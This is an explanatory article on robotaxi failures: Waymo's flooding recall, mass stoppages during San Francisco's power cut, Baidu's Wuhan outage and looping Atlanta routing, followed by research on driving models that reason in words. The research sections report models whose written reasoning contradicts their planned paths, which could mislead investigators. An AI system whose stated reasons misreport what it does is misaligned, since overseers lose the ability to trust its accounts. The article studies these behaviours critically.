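
On 20 April, the day after the five Phoenix entries, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to drive through and "proceeded at reduced speed". Waymo said its cars tended to slow but not stop for such water on higher-speed roads, and it recalled 3,791 vehicles.

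Slowing down is the right response to a puddle because it reduces spray and keeps the tyres in contact with the road. It helps much less in deep water, because whether a car floats depends mainly on the depth. A 2,200-kilogram car with a 7-square-metre underside floats once the water is about 31 centimetres above its floor, if none leaks in. The tyres lose grip well before that, and a current can then push the car off the road.

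Muddy water hides the road beneath it, so any driver will find its depth hard to judge. Cameras and lidar can show the surface but not the depth. A person estimates the depth from cues such as how much of a kerb or a parked car's wheels is still visible. The estimate has to come early, because a car doing 40 mph on a wet road needs nearly 50 metres to stop, assuming braking of 4 metres per second squared and a half-second delay. When the depth remains uncertain, the sensible choice is to stop before the water and turn round.

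Waymo has not explained why the defect affected only faster roads. One possible reason is that stopping in a live lane at 40 mph risks a crash from behind, and the planner may have given that risk more weight than the water. If so, the car made the same kind of mistake as in the example with the cones. It would have slowed down as a compromise between stopping and driving on, even though it would still enter the water.

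Signs of flooding also extended well beyond the range of the car's sensors. The National Weather Service had two flash flood warnings in effect around San Antonio that day, both for a "considerable" threat, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Rain gauges and storm reports showed that water was rising rapidly in low-lying areas. Rescuers carried out at least one swift-water rescue near the airport, which recorded 4.42 inches of rain, its third-wettest April day on record. FOX Weather gives no times, so some of these reports may have come after the car reached the water. But flash flood warnings are meant to alert people in advance, and a local driver who had received one would be much less willing to try a flooded dip in the road.

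### Restricting the cars by place and weather

Waymo's interim remedy for the flood recall relied little on the car's own decision-making. On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which a car might encounter a flooded high-speed road, in effect narrowing the operational design domain. NHTSA required an amended report describing the final remedy, which Waymo was still developing.

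Staff can apply such restrictions within hours, while new software takes weeks to write and test. A road that dips across a creek bed tends to flood in the same place each time, so Waymo can mark it on the map. Keeping cars away from the water also means they don't have to estimate its depth.

Service pauses work only if people predict where the trouble will be. In May, Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio because of flooding, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the Atlanta pause came after another Waymo car drove into a flooded street following the recall.

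On 18 November, Waymo had been watching the storm in San Francisco for hours and had reduced the number of cars on the road, but it did not suspend service until after 11 a.m., when streets were already under water. Mayor Daniel Lurie said that at least five Waymos had been stranded, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). One passenger sat at a flooded junction for half an hour before the company's staff got her car to the right-hand lane.

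At least one of these cars made the opposite mistake to the one in San Antonio. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) describes a Waymo that stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers. Two lanes of Oak Street had flooded, and the car blocked one of the few still usable. Stopping kept it out of the water but made the traffic jam worse. A human driver could have watched other vehicles get through and followed them, or at least moved aside. They would also have known that when only one or two lanes are passable, everyone needs them, including ambulances.

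Four days later, on Sunday 22 November, Waymo announced that it would pause Bay Area service before the next storms, and it stopped at 4 a.m. on Monday. "Operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads," the company wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). The decision was sensible, and Waymo gave up fairly little in a week when the mayor was asking people to avoid unnecessary travel. But Waymo's staff made that judgment rather than the cars, and they could only make it for the whole region at once. A human taxi driver can keep working through most of a storm by turning back at flooded streets.

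## The San Francisco power cut and the Atlanta cul-de-sac: many cars making one mistake

Cars that run the same software share its mistakes. Human drivers differ enough in experience and patience that they rarely all fail at the same spot. One may freeze at a confusing junction while the next gets through. Their errors are only partly independent, though, because people copy each other, as the drivers who passed the school bus on East Oltorf Street may have done, and a navigation app can send hundreds of drivers down the same lane.

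Suppose a traffic light fails on a street with two lanes in each direction, and every driver, human or software, has a 1 in 20 chance (an invented figure) of freezing at the stop line. If two people pull up side by side and decide independently, both will freeze 1 time in 400. Two cars with the same software and nearly the same view will tend to freeze together, perhaps as often as 1 time in 20. The average number of frozen cars is the same in both cases, but the identical cars block that side of the street up to 20 times as often.

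Each stopped car also becomes an obstacle for the next one. In pictures of San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025, Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if a company handles each car separately rather than as part of a larger system.

### Dark traffic lights on 20 December 2025

The power cut began with a fire at a substation belonging to PG&E, the local electricity company. Nearly a third of the city lost power on the Saturday before Christmas, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers in California are supposed to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

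Sometimes, though, a car asked remote assistance to confirm that it could go, and waited at the junction for the answer. This check is useful because a light may only seem to be off when a truck hides it or the sun is behind it, and a car that gets this wrong may drive through a red light. Waymo had introduced the checks early in its deployment and says they worked well in smaller outages.

A human driver would probably need to work out only once that the power is out. At the first dark signal, the shop windows and street lamps are dark too, so the driver expects the next few signals to be off as well. Waymo's cars detected the dark signals and had the right rule for them, but they apparently made too little use of the evidence at one junction that the next signals would also be dark. Waymo has since begun giving the cars "power outage context", which suggests they lacked it before.

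Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. The table combines that filing with Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), which draws on text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
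| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to their depot because its own buildings are losing power |
| 4 p.m. | Waymo tells the San Francisco Chronicle that it is still serving the city |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Lurie texts Mawakana that a Waymo is keeping a fire engine from a fire |
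| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up efforts to park its cars or call them back |
| 8:24 p.m. | Mawakana replies that all the locations are clear |

The requests surged around sunset. An unlit signal is harder to see against a dark sky, which may have increased the cars' uncertainty, but Waymo does not list nightfall as a cause.

Waymo kept carrying passengers for almost six hours after the first signals failed. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its staff said the company tries to get riders to their destinations, so it did not immediately cancel trips. The Voice of San Francisco also reports that PG&E's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic.

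### Why the requests piled up

At any given time, Waymo has about 70 people in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines answering requests from its cars worldwide, according to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the fleet had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the power cut, so each person covered roughly 36 cars or more.

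That can be plenty on an ordinary day, when the cars' difficulties are mostly unrelated. One car may be stuck behind a delivery van while dozens of others drive without help. In the power cut, hundreds of cars had the same difficulty within a few hours.

In an invented example, five agents each take half a minute per request, so together they can answer 10 a minute. At 8 requests a minute, most cars get an answer quickly. At 12 a minute, the queue grows by two cars every minute, and the wait gets longer until the surge ends.

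Stopped cars may also cause new requests by blocking the cars behind them. The last two columns of the table include an assumed extra request per minute for every 50 cars waiting.

| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for the newest request | Cars waiting, with blocking | Wait for the newest request, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 2 minutes | 22 | 2 minutes |
| 30 | 60 | 6 minutes | 82 | 8 minutes |
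| 60 | 120 | 12 minutes | 232 | 23 minutes |

The queue would eventually stop growing, because a waiting car sends no more requests, but by then much of the fleet would be standing still. The delay would also outlast the surge in requests. If, after an hour, requests fell back to 8 a minute, the agents would need another hour to clear the 120 waiting cars, even without any blocking.

Small changes matter a lot when agents are near capacity. A sixth agent, or one fewer request in every six, would have kept this queue from growing. Faster answers would help too, but hurried agents make more mistakes, and a wrong answer can be worse than a late one. Three weeks later in Austin, an agent wrongly answered "No" to a Waymo's question, and the car drove past a school bus as a result.

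CBS News gives a different cause, reporting that the cars lost contact with their base when the 5G mobile network failed. Billy Riggs, the San Francisco academic who defended Waymo's speed after the Santa Monica crash, told the station that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection and blamed regulators for requiring one. Lost connections probably weren't the main cause, though some cars may well have lost their signal. Waymo told the regulator that it had received too many requests from the cars, and a car with no connection can't send one.

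### How many cars stopped, and for how long

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymos spent some time in the area without power. Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" among them in its filing, an average of nearly two per car. The regulator defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which a car cannot proceed without outside help. The figure counts stops rather than cars, although SFCTA, the county's transport agency, describes it as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

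After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, at least 63 by SFCTA's count. Waymo points out that some of the 1,593 stops were unrelated to dark signals and happened at congested merges or behind other stationary vehicles. Even if every stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would still have crossed more than four dark signals for every stop.

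That ratio is a fair defence of how the cars handled a typical junction, but a poor guide to the early evening, when the requests were concentrated. Even if every stop had lasted only the minimum two minutes, the cars would have stood still for a total of 53 hours, and some stops lasted much longer. Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Waymo had been reluctant to release even the number of stops. At the regulator's conference on 9 January, covered in Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), the company claimed that its stoppage data were confidential. It disclosed the total three weeks later but reserved the right to keep such figures secret in future.

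Waymo says it knows of two cars that emergency workers moved by hand. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that city staff had moved many of the cars and had become "a default roadside assistance". SFCTA reports that at least three Waymos directly hindered emergency services, including one that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.

Waymo told the hearing that the surge of requests from its cars had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. The city therefore had the most trouble reaching the company when the most cars were stuck. Carroll's staff called the hotline 31 times, including the call that left a dispatcher on hold for 53 minutes.

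### What Waymo changed

By the end of January, Waymo had set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, so that staff can act before a long queue forms. The company can also mark a region as blacked out. This gives the cars the information that a human driver would have inferred from the dark street lamps, and they send fewer requests.

In the queue example, this would be like cutting 12 requests a minute to 8. It is a better remedy than extra agents alone, because hundreds of cars no longer need separate answers to the same question. But the marked area must be accurate. Parts of a blacked-out district may still have power, or get it back early, and a car there should not be quicker to conclude that a red light is off.

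Waymo also told the hearing that it had trained more hotline staff and begun to rank problems by urgency. It apologized for the communication failures. The supervisors, the city's elected legislators, weren't convinced the promised changes were enough, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Waymo declined to say when it would have more capacity to respond. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood wanted a workforce that could expand greatly in an emergency.

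Missy Cummings, who criticized Waymo over KitKat's death, told Reuters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require backup staff for catastrophic failures. Koopman argued that a company that mishandles a blackout should have to prove it can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be much harder, because it could knock out traffic signals, damage roads and cut the mobile network at once. Waymo, however, says in its filing that the power cut raised no safety or reliability issue for the regulator's new rules to address.

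### Stopped cars on Wuhan's ring roads

Like Waymo, the Chinese technology company Baidu has had many robotaxis stop at once. On 31 March 2026, cars from its Apollo Go service stopped on main roads across Wuhan. A traffic police officer put the number at 100 or more, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026) reports that the trouble began at 8:57 p.m. and that the city had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars.

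Some of the cars stopped in live traffic lanes. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos in which other vehicles had hit them from behind, although police said nobody was injured. One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was stuck on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road, and a journey that should have taken 20 minutes took nearly two hours. The doors opened, but he stayed inside because heavy traffic was passing. After about half an hour, a recorded voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue".

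Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had probably lost contact with Baidu's central systems and that their driving software had not failed. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日*, a commentary on a Chinese technology news site, says more firmly that the lost connection triggered a minimal-risk response, which stopped each car where it was. It names no source for this. As of July, neither Baidu nor the government had published details of the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

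If that explanation is right, the problem was a rule that took no account of the road, rather than cars misreading it. The rule left cars stationary in front of fast traffic on an elevated ring road at night. A human driver who lost phone contact with the dispatcher there would keep going to the next exit. Zhu said the cars should ideally have been able to pull over safely. Lu's car could evidently still drive, since it left the main carriageway once the emergency call system responded.

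China suspended new robotaxi permits in April and resumed them after an industry-wide safety review that ended in late June. A draft national standard completed that month requires an ADS to control the car sensibly on its own when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. Apollo Go had returned to three districts of Wuhan by 3 August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

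### Fifty cars an hour on Battleview Drive

In May 2026, empty Waymos in Atlanta repeatedly made the same error without a power cut or a lost connection. They kept driving into Battleview Drive, a dead-end street in Buckhead, turning round at the end and leaving. Residents had first noticed the cars about two months earlier, but large groups had appeared only in the previous couple of weeks, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Empty Waymos invade Atlanta neighborhood, keep circling cul-de-sac* (2026).

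One neighbour told WSB-TV, a local station, that about 50 cars had come through between 6 and 7 one morning. That is one person's estimate, though residents' videos show more than a dozen cars. At that rate, a car would pass a house halfway along the street about every 36 seconds on average, because each car passes once on the way in and again on the way out. Parents were worried because children were walking to the school bus at that time.

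A person driving the tenth car would have arrived about 11 minutes after the first. By then, several of the other nine would have been coming back out empty, and residents might have been filming from their driveways. The driver had no passenger to collect, and the street was a dead end. Most people would have guessed that something was wrong with their instructions, parked somewhere else and told the dispatcher, who could have warned the other 40.

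The Waymos could presumably detect each other well enough to avoid a collision. Each car entered a public street, turned round and drove out, so no single trip contained an obvious error. The mistake was apparent only from the number of trips. To catch it, a car would have needed to compare its trip with those of earlier cars, or someone watching the whole fleet would have needed to notice the pattern. The residents noticed it first, and they said they had contacted Waymo and received no reply.

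One resident then put a children-at-play sign in the road. It kept the Waymos out of the cul-de-sac, but at one point eight of them got stuck trying to turn round. Nobody has explained exactly why. A likely reason is that a car needs space behind it to turn in a narrow street, and the next Waymo was already there. The last car in such a line has to back out first, which fits Smith's point about clearing robotaxis in the right order. Human drivers would have waved each other back or got out and moved the sign.

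Waymo said that it worked with its "fleet partner" to fix the "routing behavior". FOX 5 Atlanta's *Why a fleet of self-driving Waymo SUVs flooded a quiet Atlanta street* also reports the company's explanation that empty cars wait in busy areas so that they can reach passengers quickly. Waymo did not say what drew the cars to Battleview Drive or how many went there. The partner is presumably Uber, which manages and dispatches Waymo's cars in Atlanta under an arrangement Waymo (2024) announced. The fault may therefore have been in the instructions for where the cars should go rather than in the software that drives them.

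### The honking car park

An earlier case shows how cars can keep triggering each other even when each one responds correctly. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars recharged and waited between rides in a car park beside blocks of flats at Second and Harrison streets in San Francisco. From 28 July they honked at each other there, sometimes in the middle of the night.

A safety feature caused the honking. ABC7 News' *Waymo shares new details on honking robotaxis in SF* (2024) explains that the software was meant to prevent slow-speed crashes, for example by honking when another vehicle backs out of a parking space and comes too close. This is useful on a street, because the other driver is usually a person who hasn't looked behind and will brake at the sound.

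In the car park, the Waymos were honking at each other. Each was probably already tracking the car that honked at it, so the horn added little. Dozens of cars were manoeuvring in a tight space, and heise online's *Honking in parking lots at night* describes the result as chain reactions.

Let r be the average number of further honks that each honk causes, for instance by making a car change its path and come too close to another. If r is less than 1, a single honk leads to a total of 1 / (1 − r) honks, including the first. To use invented values, an r of 0.1 on a street gives a total of about 1.1, while an r of 0.9 in a crowded car park gives 10. If r reaches 1, the honking continues until the cars have parked or left. The same software can therefore be almost silent in one place and unbearable in another, even though every car follows its rule.

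Testing a car among human drivers would not reveal this, because people don't all honk by the same rule. The Independent reported that Waymo said the feature had been "working great in the city" and that it had not expected so much honking in its own car parks. Human taxi drivers would have realized after the first night that they were at their own depot and that people were asleep next door.

Waymo updated the software at least twice to stop the honking, but NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix* found that it had continued. *Waymo exec. joins livestream, apologizes to SF residents for robotaxi honking mess* (Pena, 2024) reports that two changes had stopped it for a while, and that a Waymo executive apologized to residents on a livestream that a resident had been running from above the car park.

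### Correcting every car at once

Shared software has the advantage that a single correction can fix the whole fleet, as with the school buses. Waymo could also order all its cars off the road on the evening of the power cut, while the city could only advise residents to stay at home.

Shared errors are also easier to notice. Nobody complains to the city council when 50 drivers each take a wrong turn on a different street, but 50 cars on one street make the local news. Waymo's new alert relies on the same principle, since many similar requests in a short time suggest a common cause. A company that watches for such patterns could find some faults much sooner than it would from individual cars.

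How much a fleet-wide update helps depends on whether the correction is right. The updates for school buses and freeway closures reached the whole fleet, and more incidents followed both. A faulty change spreads just as widely, as with the August 2025 software release that led some Waymos to drive past school buses. Installing an update in stages limits that risk because problems can show up in a few cars first, but the other cars keep the old fault for longer. A fault like the honking might also stay hidden until many updated cars are in one place.

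A correction may also cover only the situation that prompted it. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, reports that on the Fourth of July 2026, less than seven months after the power cut, Waymos idling in the city's holiday gridlock ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. Marking blacked-out areas could not have prevented that. A taxi driver with a low battery would probably have gone to charge before the crowds left the celebrations.

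Lurie responded by asking the state for standards on how robotaxis should operate during major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported on proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking first responders. To address fleet-wide failures, such standards would need to test many cars together, with remote assistance slow or unavailable, because a single car with prompt human help would probably have handled every situation the power cut created.

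## Tests of driving models that reason in words about rare scenes

Waymo changed its software for school buses, dark traffic lights and closed freeway lanes only after its cars had mishandled them. Some researchers hope that a system with general knowledge could interpret an unusual scene correctly the first time. Much of this work uses vision-language-action models, which are neural networks that take in camera images, can describe or reason about them in words, and output a driving path.

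### From camera images to a path

*UniUGP* (2025) presents a research model from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. It works in three main steps:

1. The software turns the camera images into strings of numbers. It does the same with the words of an instruction, such as "turn left", so that one network can process both.
2. A language model that has already learned from large amounts of text and images predicts one word, adds it to the text, and predicts the next. This produces a short written chain of reasoning, for example that a worker is holding up a stop sign and the car should wait.
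3. Another part of the network produces the path. It starts with random positions and adjusts them repeatedly until they form a plausible route for the next few seconds.

To train the third step, engineers blend a recorded path, a, with random noise, ε:

blend = τ × a + (1 − τ) × ε

At τ = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded path. Suppose the recorded car was 20 metres ahead of its starting point after two seconds and the noise value is 4 metres. The halfway blend is 12 metres, and the network learns to shift it towards 20. When the network is driving, there is no recorded path, so it starts from noise and applies the shifts it has learned.

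The parts of the network that produce the words and the path exchange information as they work, so the path can reflect the network's interpretation of the scene. But the network's computation does not guarantee that the path will match the words.

The argument for using a language model is that it has learned about far more than driving. When the police tape fell in front of a Waymo in Phoenix, a system working from a list of obstacles would have removed the tape from the list. A language model has processed many descriptions of police tape and its purpose, so it might infer that the road was still closed. Yu and colleagues suggest that this common knowledge could make up for the weak reasoning of current systems, though they note that language models work very differently from human minds. The model still has to use the knowledge at the right moment and turn it into a suitable speed and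 path.

### Comparing the words with the path

*LongTail Driving Scenarios with Reasoning Traces* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models that reason in words about rare scenes. Its dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains 1,000 nine-second scenes from south-west Germany. A model receives information about the first four seconds and plans the next five. Researchers who work on self-driving explained, in English, Spanish or Chinese, what they noticed in the scenes and why the car's driver steered, braked or accelerated.

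The scenes include snow, heavy rain, construction zones, accidents and road closures. In one, the car uses the oncoming lane to get round climate activists sitting in the road. Others are less unusual. Wagner and colleagues counted night driving as rare because about 88% of the scenes in the older nuScenes dataset took place in daylight, and they included overtaking for a similar reason. Good results on their whole dataset would therefore be only weak evidence that a model notices cues such as a fallen strip of police tape.

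The first version of the study, from March 2026, tested eight models. Six were general-purpose or robotics models that can describe images, and two were driving networks that produce no written reasoning. Five of the six received a single image from the front camera, along with the car's past path and an instruction such as "drive straight on". A still image cannot show that a patrol car is weaving or a ball is rolling. The sixth, Qwen3-VL 8B, received video.

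Each planned path gets a score from 0 to 10, depending on which reference path it most resembles. A path like the expert's scores up to 10, and the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed scores up to 7. A sensible manoeuvre that ignores the instruction scores up to 4, leaving the road 1, and a crash 0. A path that resembles none of the references gets 3.5, minus any deduction for discomfort.

Without any worked examples in the prompt, Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, averaging 4.99. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 4.48, and the two driving networks scored 3.85 and 3.60. The three smaller models, whose weights are public, did very badly until the researchers added three worked examples to the prompt.

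| Average score out of 10 | No examples | Three examples | Three examples with written reasoning | Path built from the model's stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 0.05 | 4.12 | 3.36 | 4.27 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 1.18 | 4.14 | 3.47 | 4.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.11 | 3.95 | 3.80 | 4.61 |

Adding experts' reasoning to the examples lowered all three scores. Wagner and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to reason mostly from mathematics and computer code, which are a poor match for explanations of steering and braking.

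The agreement score is the share of cases in which the label for a model's path matched the label for its written reasoning. Each path received one of five speed labels, from "decelerate strongly" to "accelerate strongly", and one of five steering labels. A small language model then matched the written reasoning to the label closest in meaning, so "keep my speed" and "maintain the current speed" counted as the same action.

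| Agreement between words and path | Speed, first 3 seconds | Steering, first 3 seconds | Average over all 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral 12B | 32% | 12% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 83% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46% | 17% | 30% |

With five labels, random guessing would agree about 20% of the time, so the steering figures are no better than chance, or barely better. Some disagreements may be small, because a path just across the boundary between two labels counts as a complete mismatch. Even so, a written reason for steering right barely helped predict where these models would steer.

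### A construction zone in the rain

One KITScenes scene illustrates such a disagreement. The car is following another through a construction zone at about 20 km/h, with an instruction to drive straight on. The road is wet, and drops of water on the windscreen blur the view. The expert reports slowing down because the road bends to the right and part of it ahead has no asphalt.

In an invented example, a model correctly writes "decelerate slightly" and "steer slightly to the right", but its planned path bends right without slowing down. The path matches the text's steering label but not its speed label. At 20 km/h, the car would travel about 17 metres in three seconds.

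The researchers' remedy was to ignore the model's path and build a new one from its stated actions. They used a simple formula that treats the car as a bicycle with one steerable front wheel. In a later revision of the study, "decelerate slightly" at low speed means losing 1.286 metres per second every second. The distance covered in three seconds is then:

5.6 × 3 − ½ × 1.286 × 3² ≈ 11 metres

The car is now about 6 metres further back than on the model's own path, more than a car's length, and has slowed to about 6 km/h. The model has described the right response to the same cue in both cases. Investigators who had only the written reasoning would conclude that the car had understood the missing asphalt and acted on it.

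### Driving by the stated action

Wagner and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 3's output overall. The actions in its written reasoning matched the expert's driving better than its planned paths did. Building paths from the stated actions raised its score from 3.80 to 4.61, and the other two models improved too. In construction zones, Gemma 3's score rose from 3.83 to 5.15.

The finding is encouraging because it suggests that at least some of the models' trouble comes from turning a correct decision into positions on the road, which is much easier to fix than teaching a car what a closed lane means. But the gain depends on the measure. By the older one, the distance between the planned path and the expert's, all three models did better with plain examples and no written reasoning. At night, two of them also scored much worse when they drove by their stated actions than with plain examples.

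Coarse commands may explain part of this. After five seconds on a motorway, the revised formula puts a car that wrongly "accelerates slightly" more than 20 metres ahead of one that maintains its speed. A planner that outputs positions directly can make smaller mistakes.

The later revision also tested four models built for driving, which had learned to write out their reasoning as part of planning. On the 100 scenes set aside for validation, OneVL's words and paths agreed 72% of the time, but its average score was only 3.20. Alpamayo 2, from the chipmaker Nvidia, scored highest of the four, at 4.49, but its words and paths agreed only 53% of the time. So a model can do exactly what it wrote and still drive badly. A model that already plans good paths also has less to gain from replacing them with a few fixed commands.

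### How nuReasoning selects rare scenes

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether training on explanations makes a model drive better. The team, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the self-driving developer Motional, started with more than 100,000 30-second clips from Motional's cars. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model gave each clip a difficulty score from 1 to 10 and assigned it to one or more categories. Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 82% as valid. The finished dataset has 20,000 clips of 20 seconds each, from several American cities.

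Many of its categories match the cases described earlier:

- work zones, which make up a large share of the clips
- emergency vehicles and roadside incidents
- faulty signals, contradictory signs and people directing traffic by hand
- pedestrians, cyclists or children in risky positions
- standing water, ice and other dangerous road surfaces
- vehicles stopped in the lane, including double-parked ones.

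There are also categories for animals, debris, erratic drivers, unusual traffic patterns, poor visibility and tight clearances.

A clip could score highly only if something unusual changed the car's behaviour, for instance by making it brake, yield or change lane. This filter usefully excludes thousands of clips in which an odd object sat at the roadside, but it also tends to exclude the failures that matter most here. If a ball rolled out and the car carried on at the same speed, the evaluator was supposed to give the clip a low score, so the dataset will contain far more cues that the driver or system noticed than cues it missed.

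### Answering questions about a scene

Each clip comes with three kinds of explanation. The first describes where things are and how they are moving. The second states what the car's driver or system decided and why. The third labels alternative actions as safe, unsafe or suboptimal (safe but needlessly slow, uncomfortable or close to others). Huang and colleagues turned the explanations into questions and asked several models 16,437 of them.

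| Correct answers | Choosing where things are | Choosing the driving decision | Judging alternative actions | Giving an object's coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.2% | 54.9% | 38.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.6% | 52.6% | 56.0% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training on nuReasoning | 38.8% | 42.6% | 47.5% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, after training | 92.5% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 46.4% |
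| Qwen3.5-9B, after training | 93.3% | 74.4% | 83.4% | 52.2% |

Training made a small model much better than Google's large models at these questions. Some of that gain probably comes from learning the question format and the patterns in how people and software wrote the answers.

The models did worst at forecasting movement. Huang and colleagues counted a forecast of another road user's next five seconds as correct if it was off by no more than a metre on average. The trained Qwen3.5-9B got 0.2% of its forecasts right, and every other model got 0.0%. The test is demanding, since people could not forecast a pedestrian's steps that precisely either. But the results show the limits of general knowledge in driving, because a model may correctly infer that a child will follow the ball and still predict poorly where the child will be in two seconds.

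The explanations also call for some caution because of how the researchers produced them. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the decisions and alternatives with access to the car's future path. The researchers instructed it to treat that path as correct and, if the camera images seemed to conflict with it, to interpret the scene in a way that justified the path. Human reviewers agreed with 85% of the decisions and 76% of the judgments about alternatives, then corrected the drafts. Without the future path, the same model answered only 38% of the questions about alternatives correctly. The comparison is rough because the tasks and the other information differed, but much of the model's apparent insight may have come from seeing the path in advance.

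### Whether learning the reasons improved the driving

To test driving, Huang and colleagues built a planner called nuVLA and trained several versions of it on the same clips and recorded paths. The versions differed only in which explanations they learned from. The score for each five-second path is:

score = collisions × staying on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × similarity to the recorded driving)

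Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the researchers multiply the result by 100. The first two parts multiply everything else, so a path that causes a collision scores 0 however smooth it is.

| What nuVLA learned from | Score out of 100 | Average distance from the recorded path |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded paths only | 65.0 | 1.94 metres |
| Paths and reasons for decisions | 70.9 | 1.68 metres |
| Paths and descriptions of where things are | 70.6 | 1.60 metres |
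| Paths and all three kinds of explanation | 73.1 | 1.56 metres |

The other planners in the comparison scored between 50 and 59. Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 scored lowest and was the only one not trained on these clips.

This is fairly strong evidence that explanations help a network learn to plan, since the researchers kept everything else the same. The full version also did better under all five sets of weights they tried. Scores for avoiding collisions and staying on the road rose too, so the improvement did not come only from copying the recorded driver more closely.

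None of these versions wrote anything while planning. Huang and colleagues also trained one that wrote an explanation for each scene as it planned. It scored 70.2, slightly below the 70.9 of the version that was trained on the same kind of explanation but planned without writing one. The explanations seem to help by changing what the network learns to pay attention to during training.

### Hand-written rules about other drivers

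Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, use hand-written common-sense rules instead of a language model to correct a conventional vision system. They tested this approach in two situations in CARLA, a driving simulator.

In one case, the vision system misreads a traffic light. A rule infers that the light is red if a vehicle in front has stopped for it or a group of vehicles is crossing the car's path. In the other case, the car hasn't detected something blocking the road ahead. A rule infers an obstacle if at least two vehicles change lane at nearly the same spot within 20 seconds and no junction explains the lane changes.

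The traffic-light rules raised accuracy in all eight of the main recordings. In one, accuracy rose from 26% to 81%, while the smallest improvement was from 35% to 41%. But the vision system was a weak baseline. It only had to decide whether a red light applied to the car, and it did worse than random guessing in five of the eight recordings.

For stopped vehicles, accuracy rose from as low as 23% to 100%. Every frame in that test showed an obstruction with a group of cars changing lanes around it, so the rule could hardly fail and could not raise a false alarm. A harder test used animals that were not in the vision system's training data. To save computing, the software applied the rules only when the vision system had low confidence in a detection. It found 29% of the animals in one simulated town and 33% in the other, while the vision system alone found none.

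An engineer can read such rules and see why the car acted as it did, but the rules can still be wrong. In an example from Kimbrell and colleagues, if a group of vehicles doesn't stop for what looks like a stop sign, a driver should conclude that it probably isn't one. On East Oltorf Street in Austin, four drivers went past a school bus with its stop arms out before the Waymo did, and this rule would have supported the wrong conclusion. The rule would need an exception for school buses, then perhaps others for temporary signs and for officers waving traffic through. Yu and colleagues object to rule-based driving in general for the same reason, that rules and exceptions keep multiplying on open roads.

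### Delay and invented reasons

On a powerful graphics processor, the version of nuVLA that wrote out its reasoning took 1.7 seconds to plan a path, compared with 0.2 seconds for the version that didn't. At 25 mph, a car travels a little over 2 metres in 0.2 seconds. In 1.7 seconds it travels about 19 metres, so if a child stepped out 10 metres ahead, the car would pass that spot before the model finished planning.

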